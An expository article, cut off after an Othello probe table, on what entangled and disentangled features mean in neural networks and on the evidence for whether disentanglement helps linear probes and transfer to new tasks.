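# Entangled and disentangled features in neural networks, and how entanglement affects transfer to new tasks

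## Features, linear probes and transfer: the background

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. In between, the network computes long lists of numbers, which are often useful for tasks it wasn't trained for. For example, a network that has learned to sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object can learn to tell flowers apart with little extra training. This reuse is called transfer learning, and engineers rely on it when they lack the labelled examples or computing power to train a new network from scratch.

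How well a network transfers to new tasks depends partly on how its internal numbers are arranged. Researchers call the arrangement entangled when it mixes things that could have been kept separate, and disentangled when it keeps them separate. Research groups differ on which things they mean. "Entangled" covers at least five kinds of mixing, and a finding about one need not hold for the others.

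### Layers, representations and features

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples. Each unit (or neuron) in a layer produces one number for a given input, called its activation. The layer's activations together are its representation of the input. They form a vector, h, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

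Work on transfer mostly concerns the last layer before the output. In an image classifier, only a linear step follows that layer, so the layers up to that point must separate the classes well enough for a linear step to distinguish them. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) call this last layer the representation layer and each of its units a feature.

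Other researchers use "feature" more broadly, for any property of the input that the network computes, and they have found the word hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can interpret, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit. They leaned towards the third without committing to it. In this broader sense, a feature can be a single unit or a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of units.

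As a toy example, suppose each picture in a set shows a square or a heart in red or blue. (Researchers use similar image sets. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) describes dSprites, a collection of hearts, ellipses and squares, and a variant that gives each shape a random colour.) Shape and colour are the factors of variation, the underlying properties by which the pictures differ. Let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a heart, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Suppose also that a network's last layer has two units, which compute s + c and s − c.

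| Picture | s | c | Unit 1 (s + c) | Unit 2 (s − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue square | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Red heart | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Blue heart | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

You can't always tell the shape from either unit alone. When unit 1 reads 0, the picture could be a blue square or a red heart. But half the sum of the two units equals s, and half their difference equals c. Shape lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1) and colour along (1, −1), and the network has lost no information about either. In a large network, furriness might also have a direction, to use an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). The further the activation vector extended along that direction, the more strongly the network would represent its input as furry.

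Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that the images that most strongly activated a given unit had something in common, but so did the images that scored highest along a random direction. They concluded that meaning resides in the space as a whole rather than in single units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this quantitatively in *Network Dissection*. They took a 256-unit layer from an AlexNet image classifier trained on photographs of places and counted the visual concepts (colours, textures, objects and so on) that matched some unit. When they rotated the layer, replacing its units with random mixtures of them, the count fell by 80%. So concepts line up with units far more than chance would produce. However, this alignment adds nothing to what a classifier can achieve with the layer, because the next layer can undo the rotation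 and produce exactly the same classifications.

Not every feature is a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

### Two ways to reuse a network

The cheaper way to reuse a network is fixed-feature transfer. The engineer freezes all the weights, runs the pictures for the new task through the network, and records the representation h of each. Then the engineer trains a linear probe, a very simple model that computes a score

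w · h + b

where w holds one weight per unit and b is a constant. In the toy example, w = (½, ½) and b = 0 give +1 for every square and −1 for every heart. With more than two classes the probe has a set of weights for each class, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared these classifiers to thermometers because they take a reading at a layer without changing the network. They attached probes along the depth of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and used each one to identify the object in the picture. A probe on the raw input got 99% of the test pictures wrong. The error fell at almost every layer, reaching 31% at the last block. Later layers can't add information about the picture that earlier layers lacked, but they make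 more of it accessible to a linear readout. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file of the same lion in computer code. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph helps a person recognize the lion.

The other way is fine-tuning, in which the engineer continues training all the pretrained weights on the new task. This takes more computation and usually works better. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares both methods on twelve image-classification tasks. With ordinarily trained networks, linear probes reached 38.5% accuracy on a set of aircraft photographs and fine-tuning reached 86.2%. The gap was much smaller on a set of flowers, where linear probes reached 91.8% and fine-tuning 97.1%.

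The aircraft figures show why fixed-feature transfer tests a representation more directly than fine-tuning does. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the frozen network's activations, so its success depends on what the network already makes available. Fine-tuning can change the representation, so a good result may depend little on the original one. Researchers therefore often report both. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026), for instance, pairs a linear probe on the frozen network with fine-tuning on between 1% and 100% of the labelled signs.

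High probe accuracy means that a property can be decoded from the activations, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, stresses that the network may not use it. Low accuracy can mean that the probe's labels describe the information differently from the way the network encodes it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers asked instead whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network had encoded the board linearly all along, but by player rather than by colour. A good score on a tidy benchmark can also make a representation look better than it is, a concern that *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) raises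 about hospital images, which vary more than test collections do.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Some of the most puzzling evidence about transfer comes from networks trained to withstand adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues found that a change to a picture too slight for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it, and they gave these altered pictures their name. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the changes as small but intentionally worst-case perturbations. In one experiment by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% with random noise that left the digits hardly readable, but fell to zero with adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some trained on different examples, which suggests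 that the weakness is related to the data and not only to chance in one training run.

Adversarial training is the standard remedy. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how wrong the network's output is for a picture x with correct label y. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the most damaging permitted change δ to each picture:

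minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum represents the worst effect a small change can have, and the outer minimum represents the training that protects against it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the approach as empirically successful.

The robustness level, ε, sets the largest permitted change. At ε = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary training. Salman and colleagues measure the size of a change, ‖δ‖, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. They describe networks with ε = 3 as highly robust, although the changes this permits are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and ε = 3 allows a shift of less than 1% in every value at once, or a switch from black to white in three pixels.

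In the experiments of Springer and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, robust training at ε = 0.5 lowered ordinary test accuracy from 94.1% to 86.5%. A likely reason is that some patterns help to predict the label but do not survive small changes to the image, so a robust network cannot rely on them. Salman and colleagues found that robust networks often do better than standard ones on new tasks, despite their lower accuracy on the original task.

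### Five things that researchers call entangled

Entanglement is one possible explanation for that surprise, but only if we specify what is mixed with what. The squares and hearts can illustrate all five meanings of entanglement.

*Entangled factors.* The two units in the table entangle shape with colour, because both units change when either factor changes. This counts as entanglement only if the definition requires each factor to have its own unit. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) requires only that each factor have its own subspace, and *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) lets that subspace have several dimensions. By that standard, the two diagonal directions in the table already separate shape and colour.

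*Entangled classes.* If the task is to name the shape, squares form one class and hearts the other. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, call classes entangled when members of different classes lie close together relative to members of the same class. For example, a red square might lie close to a red heart and far from a blue square.

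*Superposition.* If the pictures also vary in whether they have a border, a stripe or a shadow, there are five features but still only two units. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some overlap, and a readout of one feature picks up a false signal, called interference, from its neighbours. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five evenly spaced directions. When two adjacent features are both present at strength 1, the readout for each is 1.31 instead of 1.

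*Entangled functions.* When a network draws a heart, adjusting the part that sets the colour may also bend the outline. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call functions that disturb one another in this way "entangled". Their example is a group of neurons that changes both a person's hair colour and the foliage in the background.

*Entangled robust and non-robust features.* The outline of a heart is a robust feature because it survives any small change to the pixels. A faint pattern along the heart's edge might predict "heart" just as well, but it is non-robust if such a change can erase it. Springer and colleagues call a non-robust feature entangled with a robust one if its pattern is part of the larger shape, as whiskers are part of a cat. A non-robust pattern unrelated to the shape, such as a quirk of the data set, is not entangled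 with it.

A representation can be entangled in one of these senses but not another, even in very small examples. The units in the table mix shape and colour without any superposition, because the two diagonal directions are at right angles. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same 45-degree rotation to make this point in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Superposition can also occur without any feature spreading over more than one neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, which puts 200 features in 100 dimensions. In a network whose two units compute s and 3c, each factor has its own unit, so the factors are fully disentangled. But a red square is at distance 2 from a red heart and distance 6 from a blue square, so the shape classes are entangled.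 A linear probe can still classify every shape correctly from the first unit.

So "entanglement helps" and "entanglement hurts" can both be true. Frosst and colleagues rewarded networks during training for entangling the classes in their hidden layers, and average test accuracy rose slightly, from 98.82% to 99.16% on handwritten digits and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. These figures measure performance on the original task, not transfer. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that entangled functions harm generalization in large models. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied how entangled factors affect later tasks. Separating the factors more cleanly did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn those tasks.

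## Entangled factors of variation, and whether separating them helps transfer

Separating the factors of variation should make new tasks easier. If one unit tracks an object's shape and another tracks its colour, a classifier for shape can use only the first unit, so it should need few examples and keep working when the colours change. Many researchers adopted this idea before anyone had tested it thoroughly, and *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes it as an "informal motivation" for work on disentanglement. Large tests began in 2018, and their results seem to conflict. One reason is that researchers use "disentangled" in both a strict and a looser sense. Another is that disentangled representations often also hold more usable information, so it is hard to tell whether the disentanglement or the extra information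 helped.

### One unit per factor, or one subspace per factor

Under the strict definition of disentanglement, each unit encodes exactly one factor, and each factor is encoded in exactly one unit. Nai, Wen and colleagues call this dimension-wise disentanglement in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks* (2024). It combines two properties that van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues treat separately in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019). A representation is modular if each unit responds to only one factor, and compact if each factor takes up only one or a few units.

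Researchers mostly agree that disentangled features should be modular, but not that they should be compact. An object rotated by 359 degrees looks almost the same as one rotated by 1 degree, but a single unit that runs from 0 to 360 puts them at opposite ends of its range. Two units that compute the sine and cosine of the angle avoid this jump. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, found several units that behaved roughly like this in networks trained on pictures of a teapot.

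Under the looser definition, each factor needs only its own subspace, which can lie at any angle to the units. In the example of squares and hearts, the units s + c and s − c meet this definition but not the strict one. Rotating a representation never affects the looser kind of disentanglement, since the subspaces rotate with it, but it can destroy the strict kind.

Some representations fail both tests. Suppose the two units compute s and s × c. The network keeps all the information about colour, because multiplying the two units together gives c. But the s × c unit outputs +1 for both red squares and blue hearts, so no direction in the space represents colour.

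### Scoring a representation

Eastwood and Williams proposed one of the standard measures, often called DCI after its three parts: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It requires pictures whose factors are known. For each factor, the researcher trains a model to predict that factor from all the units, then records how much the prediction relies on each unit. With a linear model, a unit's importance is the size of its weight. With a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, it depends on how often the trees use that unit.

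The result is a matrix R, where R_ij is the importance of unit i for predicting factor j. Here is an invented example with three units and two factors.

| | Shape | Colour | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Unit 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

*Disentanglement* looks along the rows and measures how far each unit specializes in one factor. Dividing a row by its total gives proportions P_ij, and the score for unit i is

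D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log P_ij

where the base of the logarithm is the number of factors, here 2. The score is 1 if the unit matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Unit 1 has proportions 0.9 and 0.1 and scores 0.53. Unit 2 scores 1 and unit 3 scores 0. The overall score weights each unit by its share of the total importance, so that nearly idle units count for little: 0.5 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.67.

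*Completeness* measures how far each factor is concentrated in one unit. It applies the same formula down the columns, with the number of units as the base. Shape scores 0.70 because it is concentrated mostly in unit 1. Colour is more spread out and scores 0.42.

*Informativeness* is the prediction error itself. A low error means that the representation holds the factors in a form the model can read.

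These scores can diverge widely. With the units s + c and s − c, predicting either factor requires both units equally, so disentanglement and completeness are both 0. But a linear model can predict both factors without error, so informativeness is perfect.

The scores also depend on the prediction model. Eastwood and Williams trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the picture from them, on computer-drawn teapots that varied in viewing angle and colour. The same representation had a disentanglement score of 0.67 with a linear model and 0.86 with a random forest. Scores are also not comparable between representations with different numbers of units, according to *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025).

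The mutual information gap takes the two units that share the most information with a factor and subtracts the second unit's amount from the first's, so it mainly measures compactness. The FactorVAE score mainly measures modularity, and is based on whether a classifier can identify from the units which factor was held fixed while the others varied.

### Why unlabelled pictures are not enough

Locatello and colleagues proved that networks cannot discover the factors from pictures alone without further assumptions. Researchers had hoped they could, because labels for every factor are rarely available.

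The argument is easiest to follow with two factors. Suppose a program draws discs that vary in size and brightness. It picks two numbers, a for size and b for brightness, independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Now define two mixtures:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

Because a and b follow bell curves, u and v are also independent and follow the same curve. So a different program could pick u and v first, work out a and b from them, and draw the disc. Both programs would produce the same pictures with the same frequencies.

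Suppose a network learns one unit for a and one for b. Its representation is perfectly disentangled if the first program made the pictures, but entangled if the program that starts from u and v made them, because changing u alone then changes both units. The pictures give no evidence about which program made them, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinitely many pictures would not help.

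The theorem extends this example to any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution. There are infinitely many ways to remix them so that every new variable depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same. This holds even for distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones.

Disentangling may still work in practice. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have a structure that the right method could exploit. But something other than the images, such as the network's design or a hint about the factors, has to favour the intended solution.

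Locatello and colleagues tested how well existing methods worked without such hints. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of pictures. All six methods were variational autoencoders with an extra term in the training objective that encourages disentanglement, for example by pushing the units to vary independently. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and the strength of the extra term together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point of each training run. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

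However, a little supervision can help a lot. In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) trained some of their networks on pairs of pictures that differed in exactly one factor, and 29% of these networks scored above 0.99 for disentanglement. The networks trained without the pairs learned entangled representations, as one would expect from the theorem.

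### Do new tasks need fewer examples?

Locatello and colleagues chose a simple new task and trained classifiers to predict the factors themselves from the frozen representation. They divided each classifier's accuracy with 100 training examples by its accuracy with 10,000. A high ratio means that the classifier did nearly as well with 100 examples as with 10,000. More disentangled representations did not reliably have higher ratios.

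This evidence against disentanglement is weaker than it may seem. The ratio ignores the level of accuracy, so a representation that takes a classifier from 40% to 50% scores the same as one that takes it from 80% to 100%. Locatello and colleagues also warned that few of their models were well disentangled, and that models trained with some supervision might behave differently.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues chose a harder task, modelled on the picture puzzles in IQ tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. In every row, one or more factors, such as the objects' colour, stay constant, and the solver must choose which of six candidates completes the pattern. The researchers trained 360 encoders (the part of an autoencoder that produces the representation) and then ten puzzle-solving networks on each.

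Here disentanglement was associated with faster learning. During the first 20,000 training steps, the solvers' accuracy correlated strongly with the FactorVAE score of the representation. It correlated much less with how accurately the autoencoder could reconstruct its images, which is a rough measure of how much information the representation holds. By 100,000 steps, the correlation with disentanglement was no longer strong, and reconstruction accuracy had become the better predictor. Van Steenkiste and colleagues suggest that a network with enough examples can learn to work with an entangled representation.

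"Few examples" is relative here. Each training step used 32 new puzzles, so a solver had trained on 640,000 by step 20,000. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on one of the two picture sets, using encoders trained on pairs of pictures, and the benefit again appeared only early in training.

### When the new pictures look different

Transfer often involves a change in the data as well as in the task. Dittadi and colleagues asked whether disentanglement helps with such changes, and distinguished two cases that earlier work had conflated. In the first, the encoder was trained on the new kind of picture, but the classifier on top of it was not. In the second, neither was trained on it.

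They used a million simulated pictures of a robot finger and a coloured cube, with seven factors: three joint angles, the cube's position along two axes, its rotation and its colour. They trained 1,080 encoders on cubes of eight colours, then trained simple models on top of each encoder to predict the factors. Some of these simple models were trained only on pictures of red cubes and tested on the other seven colours. They left colour out of the score, so it measured whether a model could still locate the cube and the finger when the colour changed.

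When the encoder had been trained on the new colours, more disentangled representations gave smaller errors. Entanglement increases the error because a unit that mixes position with colour will shift when the colour changes, and a model trained only on red cubes will predict that the cube has moved.

The size of the benefit depended on the prediction model. The correlation was strong for boosted decision trees and mild for small neural networks. A decision tree tests one unit at a time (for example, whether unit 3 is above 0.2), so it works best when each factor has its own unit. A neural network first computes weighted sums of the units, as a linear probe does, so it can undo some of the mixing.

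When the pictures were new to the encoder as well, disentanglement made little difference. For simulated cubes in unfamiliar colours, the correlation was weaker than before, though still noticeable with decision trees. For 1,809 photographs of the real robot, it was minor at best. An encoder that separates the factors in familiar pictures may encode unfamiliar ones incorrectly. Adding random noise to the training pictures helped much more, and the models could then predict the cube's position in real photographs with an average error below 5% on each axis.

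Several of the same researchers went on to test robot control in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021). They trained 11,520 control programs, or policies, on top of 240 encoders. The policies learned by trial and error to reach for a cube or push it to a target. Training used four cube colours, and testing used others.

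In the reaching task, disentanglement correlated only weakly with success on colours the encoder had seen in training, and not at all with success on colours it hadn't. Träuble and colleagues thought the policies might have no incentive to use the separate factors, so they repeated the training with a penalty that pushed each policy to rely on fewer inputs. The policies did better on new colours, but their success still had no clear link with disentanglement. The best predictor of success was whether simple models trained to predict the factors stayed accurate under the same kind of change, which takes much less computation to test.

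### From correlation to cause

Even the positive results are correlations across many trained encoders, and encoders that differ in disentanglement also differ in other ways, most obviously in informativeness, which is how accurately they capture the factors. If the encoders that separate the factors well also capture them accurately, a benefit of accuracy will look like a benefit of separation.

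Träuble and colleagues tested this directly. For each representation, they found the five others from which a small neural network could predict the factors about equally well. They used the success of policies using those five to estimate how well policies using the original representation should do. The difference between actual and estimated success did not correlate with disentanglement.

Nai and colleagues did the same for the picture puzzles, in a much larger version of the experiment by van Steenkiste and colleagues. They trained 720 encoders and 7,200 puzzle solvers. Half of the encoders were autoencoders designed for disentanglement. The other half used BYOL, a general-purpose method that trains a network to give similar representations to differently altered copies of the same picture and is not designed to separate the factors. The table shows the accuracy of the best encoder of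 each type with two kinds of solver, with disentanglement scores on a measure called MED in brackets.

| Pictures | Solver | Disentangling autoencoder | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes | Relation network | 84.8% (0.60) | 87.1% (0.13) |
| 3DShapes | Transformer | 87.0% (0.68) | 88.0% (0.12) |
| Abstract dSprites | Relation network | 68.7% (0.29) | 72.2% (0.13) |
| Abstract dSprites | Transformer | 66.4% (0.29) | 78.1% (0.13) |

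On 3DShapes, BYOL's lead is within the variation between solvers trained on the same encoder, so it could be chance. On Abstract dSprites, the lead is larger than that variation, most clearly with the transformer. So a representation can score very low on disentanglement without doing worse on a task that depends on the factors. Low scores may be common among general-purpose networks. In *Disentangled representations of microscopy images*, features from DINO, a widely used image network, had a mutual information gap of 3%, compared with 40% for a representation trained to be disentangled.

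Across all the encoders, the best predictor of puzzle accuracy was always some measure of how well a linear model could recover the factors. Disentanglement scores predicted accuracy fairly well among the autoencoders, but only weakly or even negatively among the BYOL networks. Nai and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers credited disentanglement with a benefit that came from informativeness, partly because they underestimated how much a linear model could recover. Among representations with similar informativeness, the more disentangled ones had only a slight advantage, and only in the first 2,000 steps of training.

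This comparison has its own weakness, which Eastwood and Williams had anticipated. A linear model can extract only information that is explicit in the representation, so its accuracy depends partly on how well the network has separated the factors. If separating the factors helps by making them easier to read, comparing only representations that are equally easy to read hides the benefit. The dependence of accuracy on separation is weaker for the robot policies, because Träuble and colleagues measured informativeness with a neural network, which can extract more than a linear model can.

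The evidence counts against the strict kind of disentanglement more than the looser kind. Rotating a representation can take its disentanglement score from 1 to 0 without changing what a linear model can read from it. If two representations are equally readable and equally useful, giving each factor its own unit adds little. By contrast, a mixture like s and s × c makes colour unreadable to a linear model, but Nai and colleagues excluded this effect from their comparison by matching representations on readability.

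Supervision is a confounder as well as informativeness. In the robot pictures, the most disentangled encoders were trained on pairs, which themselves contain information about the factors. Some of the advantage that Dittadi and colleagues found may come from that extra supervision. Their results with decision trees also show that a benefit can depend on which model is trained on the representation.

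To show that separating the factors improves transfer, researchers would have to change only the separation, and few experiments come close. Ren, Galkin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings*, trained one network to reproduce the true factors before it learned the task, and it beat four alternatives on unseen combinations of factors. But labels for the true factors improve the information a network encodes as well as how it arranges that information. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) has a similar limitation. Classifiers trained on a disentangled code generalized better than classifiers trained on the entangled input. With 100 training examples, the classifiers trained on the code scored 0.987 in a demanding test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is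 perfect. However, the code came from a network that had already learned several tasks, and the entangled input did not benefit from that training.

In the cleanest intervention, Bau and colleagues rotated an image classifier's representation, which removed most of the match between individual units and concepts without reducing what the next layer could compute.

### Subspaces in language and speech models

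Measures like DCI assume that researchers know the true factors and that each should have its own unit. Neither assumption suits a large network trained on natural text or speech, so recent work tends to score groups of units or subspaces instead.

*GDLAM* (2026) presents a robot-training model that splits its code for each action into four blocks. The model scored far above earlier ones on three measures of disentanglement, without losing information about the action. The comparison favours it, though, because each earlier model was treated as a single block, which left nothing to separate.

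Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, offer a more general approach. They take two concepts, such as a person's gender and profession, estimate a subspace for one of them, and ask four questions with linear probes:

- *Retention*: how accurately can a probe read the concept inside its subspace?
- *Leakage*: how accurately can a probe still read it after someone removes the subspace?
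- *Purity*: how often does a probe fail to read the other concept inside the subspace?
- *Interference*: how often does a probe fail to read the other concept after the removal?

High retention with low leakage means the subspace contains the concept, and high purity with low interference means it is disentangled from the other concept.

Naowarat and colleagues first applied this to short biographies processed by BERT, a language model. They estimated the gender subspace in two ways, using the weights of an ordinary linear probe and using LEACE, a method for erasing concepts. Both subspaces predicted gender with 99.3% accuracy. After they removed the probe's subspace, another probe still reached 98.7%. Removing the LEACE subspace cut accuracy to 58.6%, not far above the 53.5% that comes from always guessing the more common gender. BERT evidently stores gender redundantly, so a probe can find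 a subspace that predicts gender well without finding all of the gender information.

Disentanglement also depended on which subspace was removed. Removing the gender subspace raised the profession error only slightly, from 25.3% to 26.5%, but removing the profession subspace raised the gender error from 0.9% to 15.1%. With 28 professions to distinguish, the profession subspace is much larger, so removing it also removes some of the gender information.

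The researchers then looked for subspaces for speech sounds and speaker identity in HuBERT, a network trained on recorded speech. They estimated the subspaces from 40 speakers and tested them on 40 others. The table gives the results for LEACE, with the best achievable value in brackets.

| Measure | Speech sounds | Speaker identity |
|---|---|---|
| Retention (higher is better) | 82.6% (87.8%) | 48.9% (79.9%) |
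| Leakage (lower is better) | 29.6% (7.8%) | 54.4% (2.7%) |
| Purity (higher is better) | 94.3% (97.3%) | 88.3% (92.2%) |
| Interference (lower is better) | 21.2% (20.1%) | 12.5% (12.2%) |

The two subspaces are almost fully disentangled. The subspace for sounds works well on new voices, but the speaker subspace misses much of what distinguishes the new speakers. Estimating the speaker subspace from 1,172 people and using 500 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions raised retention to 77.4% and cut leakage to 6.9%. It also cut purity to 30.2%, so a probe could now identify about 70% of the speech sounds from the "speaker" subspace. An engineer trying to recognize unfamiliar voices would therefore do better to give the probe HuBERT's whole representation than a small speaker subspace, even one that is well separated from the sounds.

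## What a linear probe can read from an entangled representation

A linear probe can undo some kinds of mixing completely. Other kinds make its readings noisier, and some prevent it from reading a factor at all. Even when a representation separates the factors, a probe can be unreliable if those factors were correlated in its training data.

### Linear mixtures

Suppose that z is a list of factors and that a network's last layer computes h = Az, where the matrix A mixes them. If A is invertible, a second matrix, A⁻¹, undoes the mixing. Take any probe that would give the score w · z on the unmixed factors. A probe on the mixed units with weights v = (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives every picture the same score:

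v · h = w · (A⁻¹Az) = w · z

So linear probes can compute the same functions from the mixed representation as from the unmixed one. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove that training also finds the same function from either representation, provided that it optimizes only the fit to the data and that there is a single best fit.

Many different sets of weights can fit a small training set about equally well, so engineers often add a penalty on the weights. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights. The lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values (an L1 penalty), which pushes many weights to exactly zero and so favours probes that use few units.

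Rotating a representation changes the lasso penalty but not the ridge penalty. If one unit computes s and another computes c, a linear probe recovers s with the weights (1, 0). If the units instead compute (s + c)/√2 and (s − c)/√2, the weights are (0.71, 0.71). The squared weights, which ridge regression penalizes, add up to 1 in both cases, so its predictions stay the same. The absolute values, which the lasso penalizes, add up to 1 before the rotation and 1.41 after it. With 100 units and a random rotation, the weights for a single factor spread over all the units and their absolute values add up to about 8, so the lasso penalizes the correct weights about eight times as much as before the rotation.

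Lachapelle and colleagues measured the effect of entanglement in a simulation with 100 features, only five of which affected the target. They compared the original features with a randomly rotated copy, and scored each probe by R², the share of the target's variation that it explains (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average). With 25 training examples, the lasso on the original features scored above 0.5, while the lasso on the rotated features and ridge regression on either set scored close to zero. The lasso reached its best score with 50 examples on the original features and 150 on the rotated ones. The advantage of the lasso on the original features shrank when 80 of the 100 features affected the target.

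In this case, separating the factors clearly reduces the number of examples a new task needs, but the benefit depends on the task involving few factors and the probe favouring few units. Disentanglement may have helped the decision trees in the robot experiments of Dittadi and colleagues for a similar reason.

Training with sparse probes can also lead a network to learn disentangled features. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that if a network learns one representation for a very large number of tasks, and each task's probe may use only as many features as the task requires, the best representation is disentangled. The proof requires that, for every feature, the tasks that don't use it together use all the others. With an L1 penalty in place of the strict limit, the method recovered the factors of simple computer-drawn scenes even when those factors were strongly correlated. On a benchmark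 of photographs, the sparse probes used only some of the features and were about as accurate as ordinary probes.

### Overlapping directions

A rotation keeps feature directions at right angles, while other invertible mixtures tilt them towards each other. The tilt makes no difference to a linear probe if the activations contain only the features, but any other variation in the activations acts as noise, which the tilt amplifies in the probe's output.

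Let d₁ and d₂ be the directions of two features, each of length 1, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. The representation is

h = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + noise

where the noise has variance σ² in every unit. To read s₁ while cancelling s₂, a probe needs w · d₁ = 1 and w · d₂ = 0. The shortest weight vector that meets both conditions is

w = (d₁ − ρd₂) / (1 − ρ²)

The probe's weight vector has squared length 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two feature directions, so the noise in the probe's score has variance σ²/(1 − ρ²). This variance is σ² when the directions are at right angles, 1.33σ² at a cosine of 0.5, 5.3σ² at 0.9 and 50σ² at 0.99.

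With two units, d₁ could be (1, 0) and d₂ about (0.90, 0.44), which gives a cosine of 0.9 between them. The probe's weights are then 1 and −2.06. The large negative weight on unit 2 cancels s₂, but it also adds about twice that unit's noise to the score.

A probe can cancel s₂ only partly. Reading along d₁ keeps the noise low but leaves 0.9 × s₂ in the output as interference. Least squares, the usual way to fit a regression, finds the balance between noise and interference that minimizes the average squared error. If the two features are independent with variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.1, that error is 0.275 at a cosine of 0.9, compared with 0.091 at right angles. More training examples don't remove this difference. In a layer with more features than dimensions, no probe can cancel all the other features at once.

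### Nonlinear mixtures

In the previous section's example, one unit computes s and the other s × c, which hides colour from a linear probe. A probe on these units computes the score w₁s + w₂sc + b. Red squares score b + w₁ + w₂ and red hearts b − w₁ − w₂, so red pictures average b. Blue squares score b + w₁ − w₂ and blue hearts b − w₁ + w₂, so blue pictures also average b. Because the averages are equal whatever the weights, no threshold can put all the red pictures on one side and all the blue ones on the other.

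The Othello network described earlier has the same structure. It encodes each disc's owner (the player about to move or the opponent), so working out the disc's colour also requires knowing whose turn it is. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared several probes on the network's last layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
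|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 74.4% |
| Small neural network | black, white, empty | 98.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.5% |

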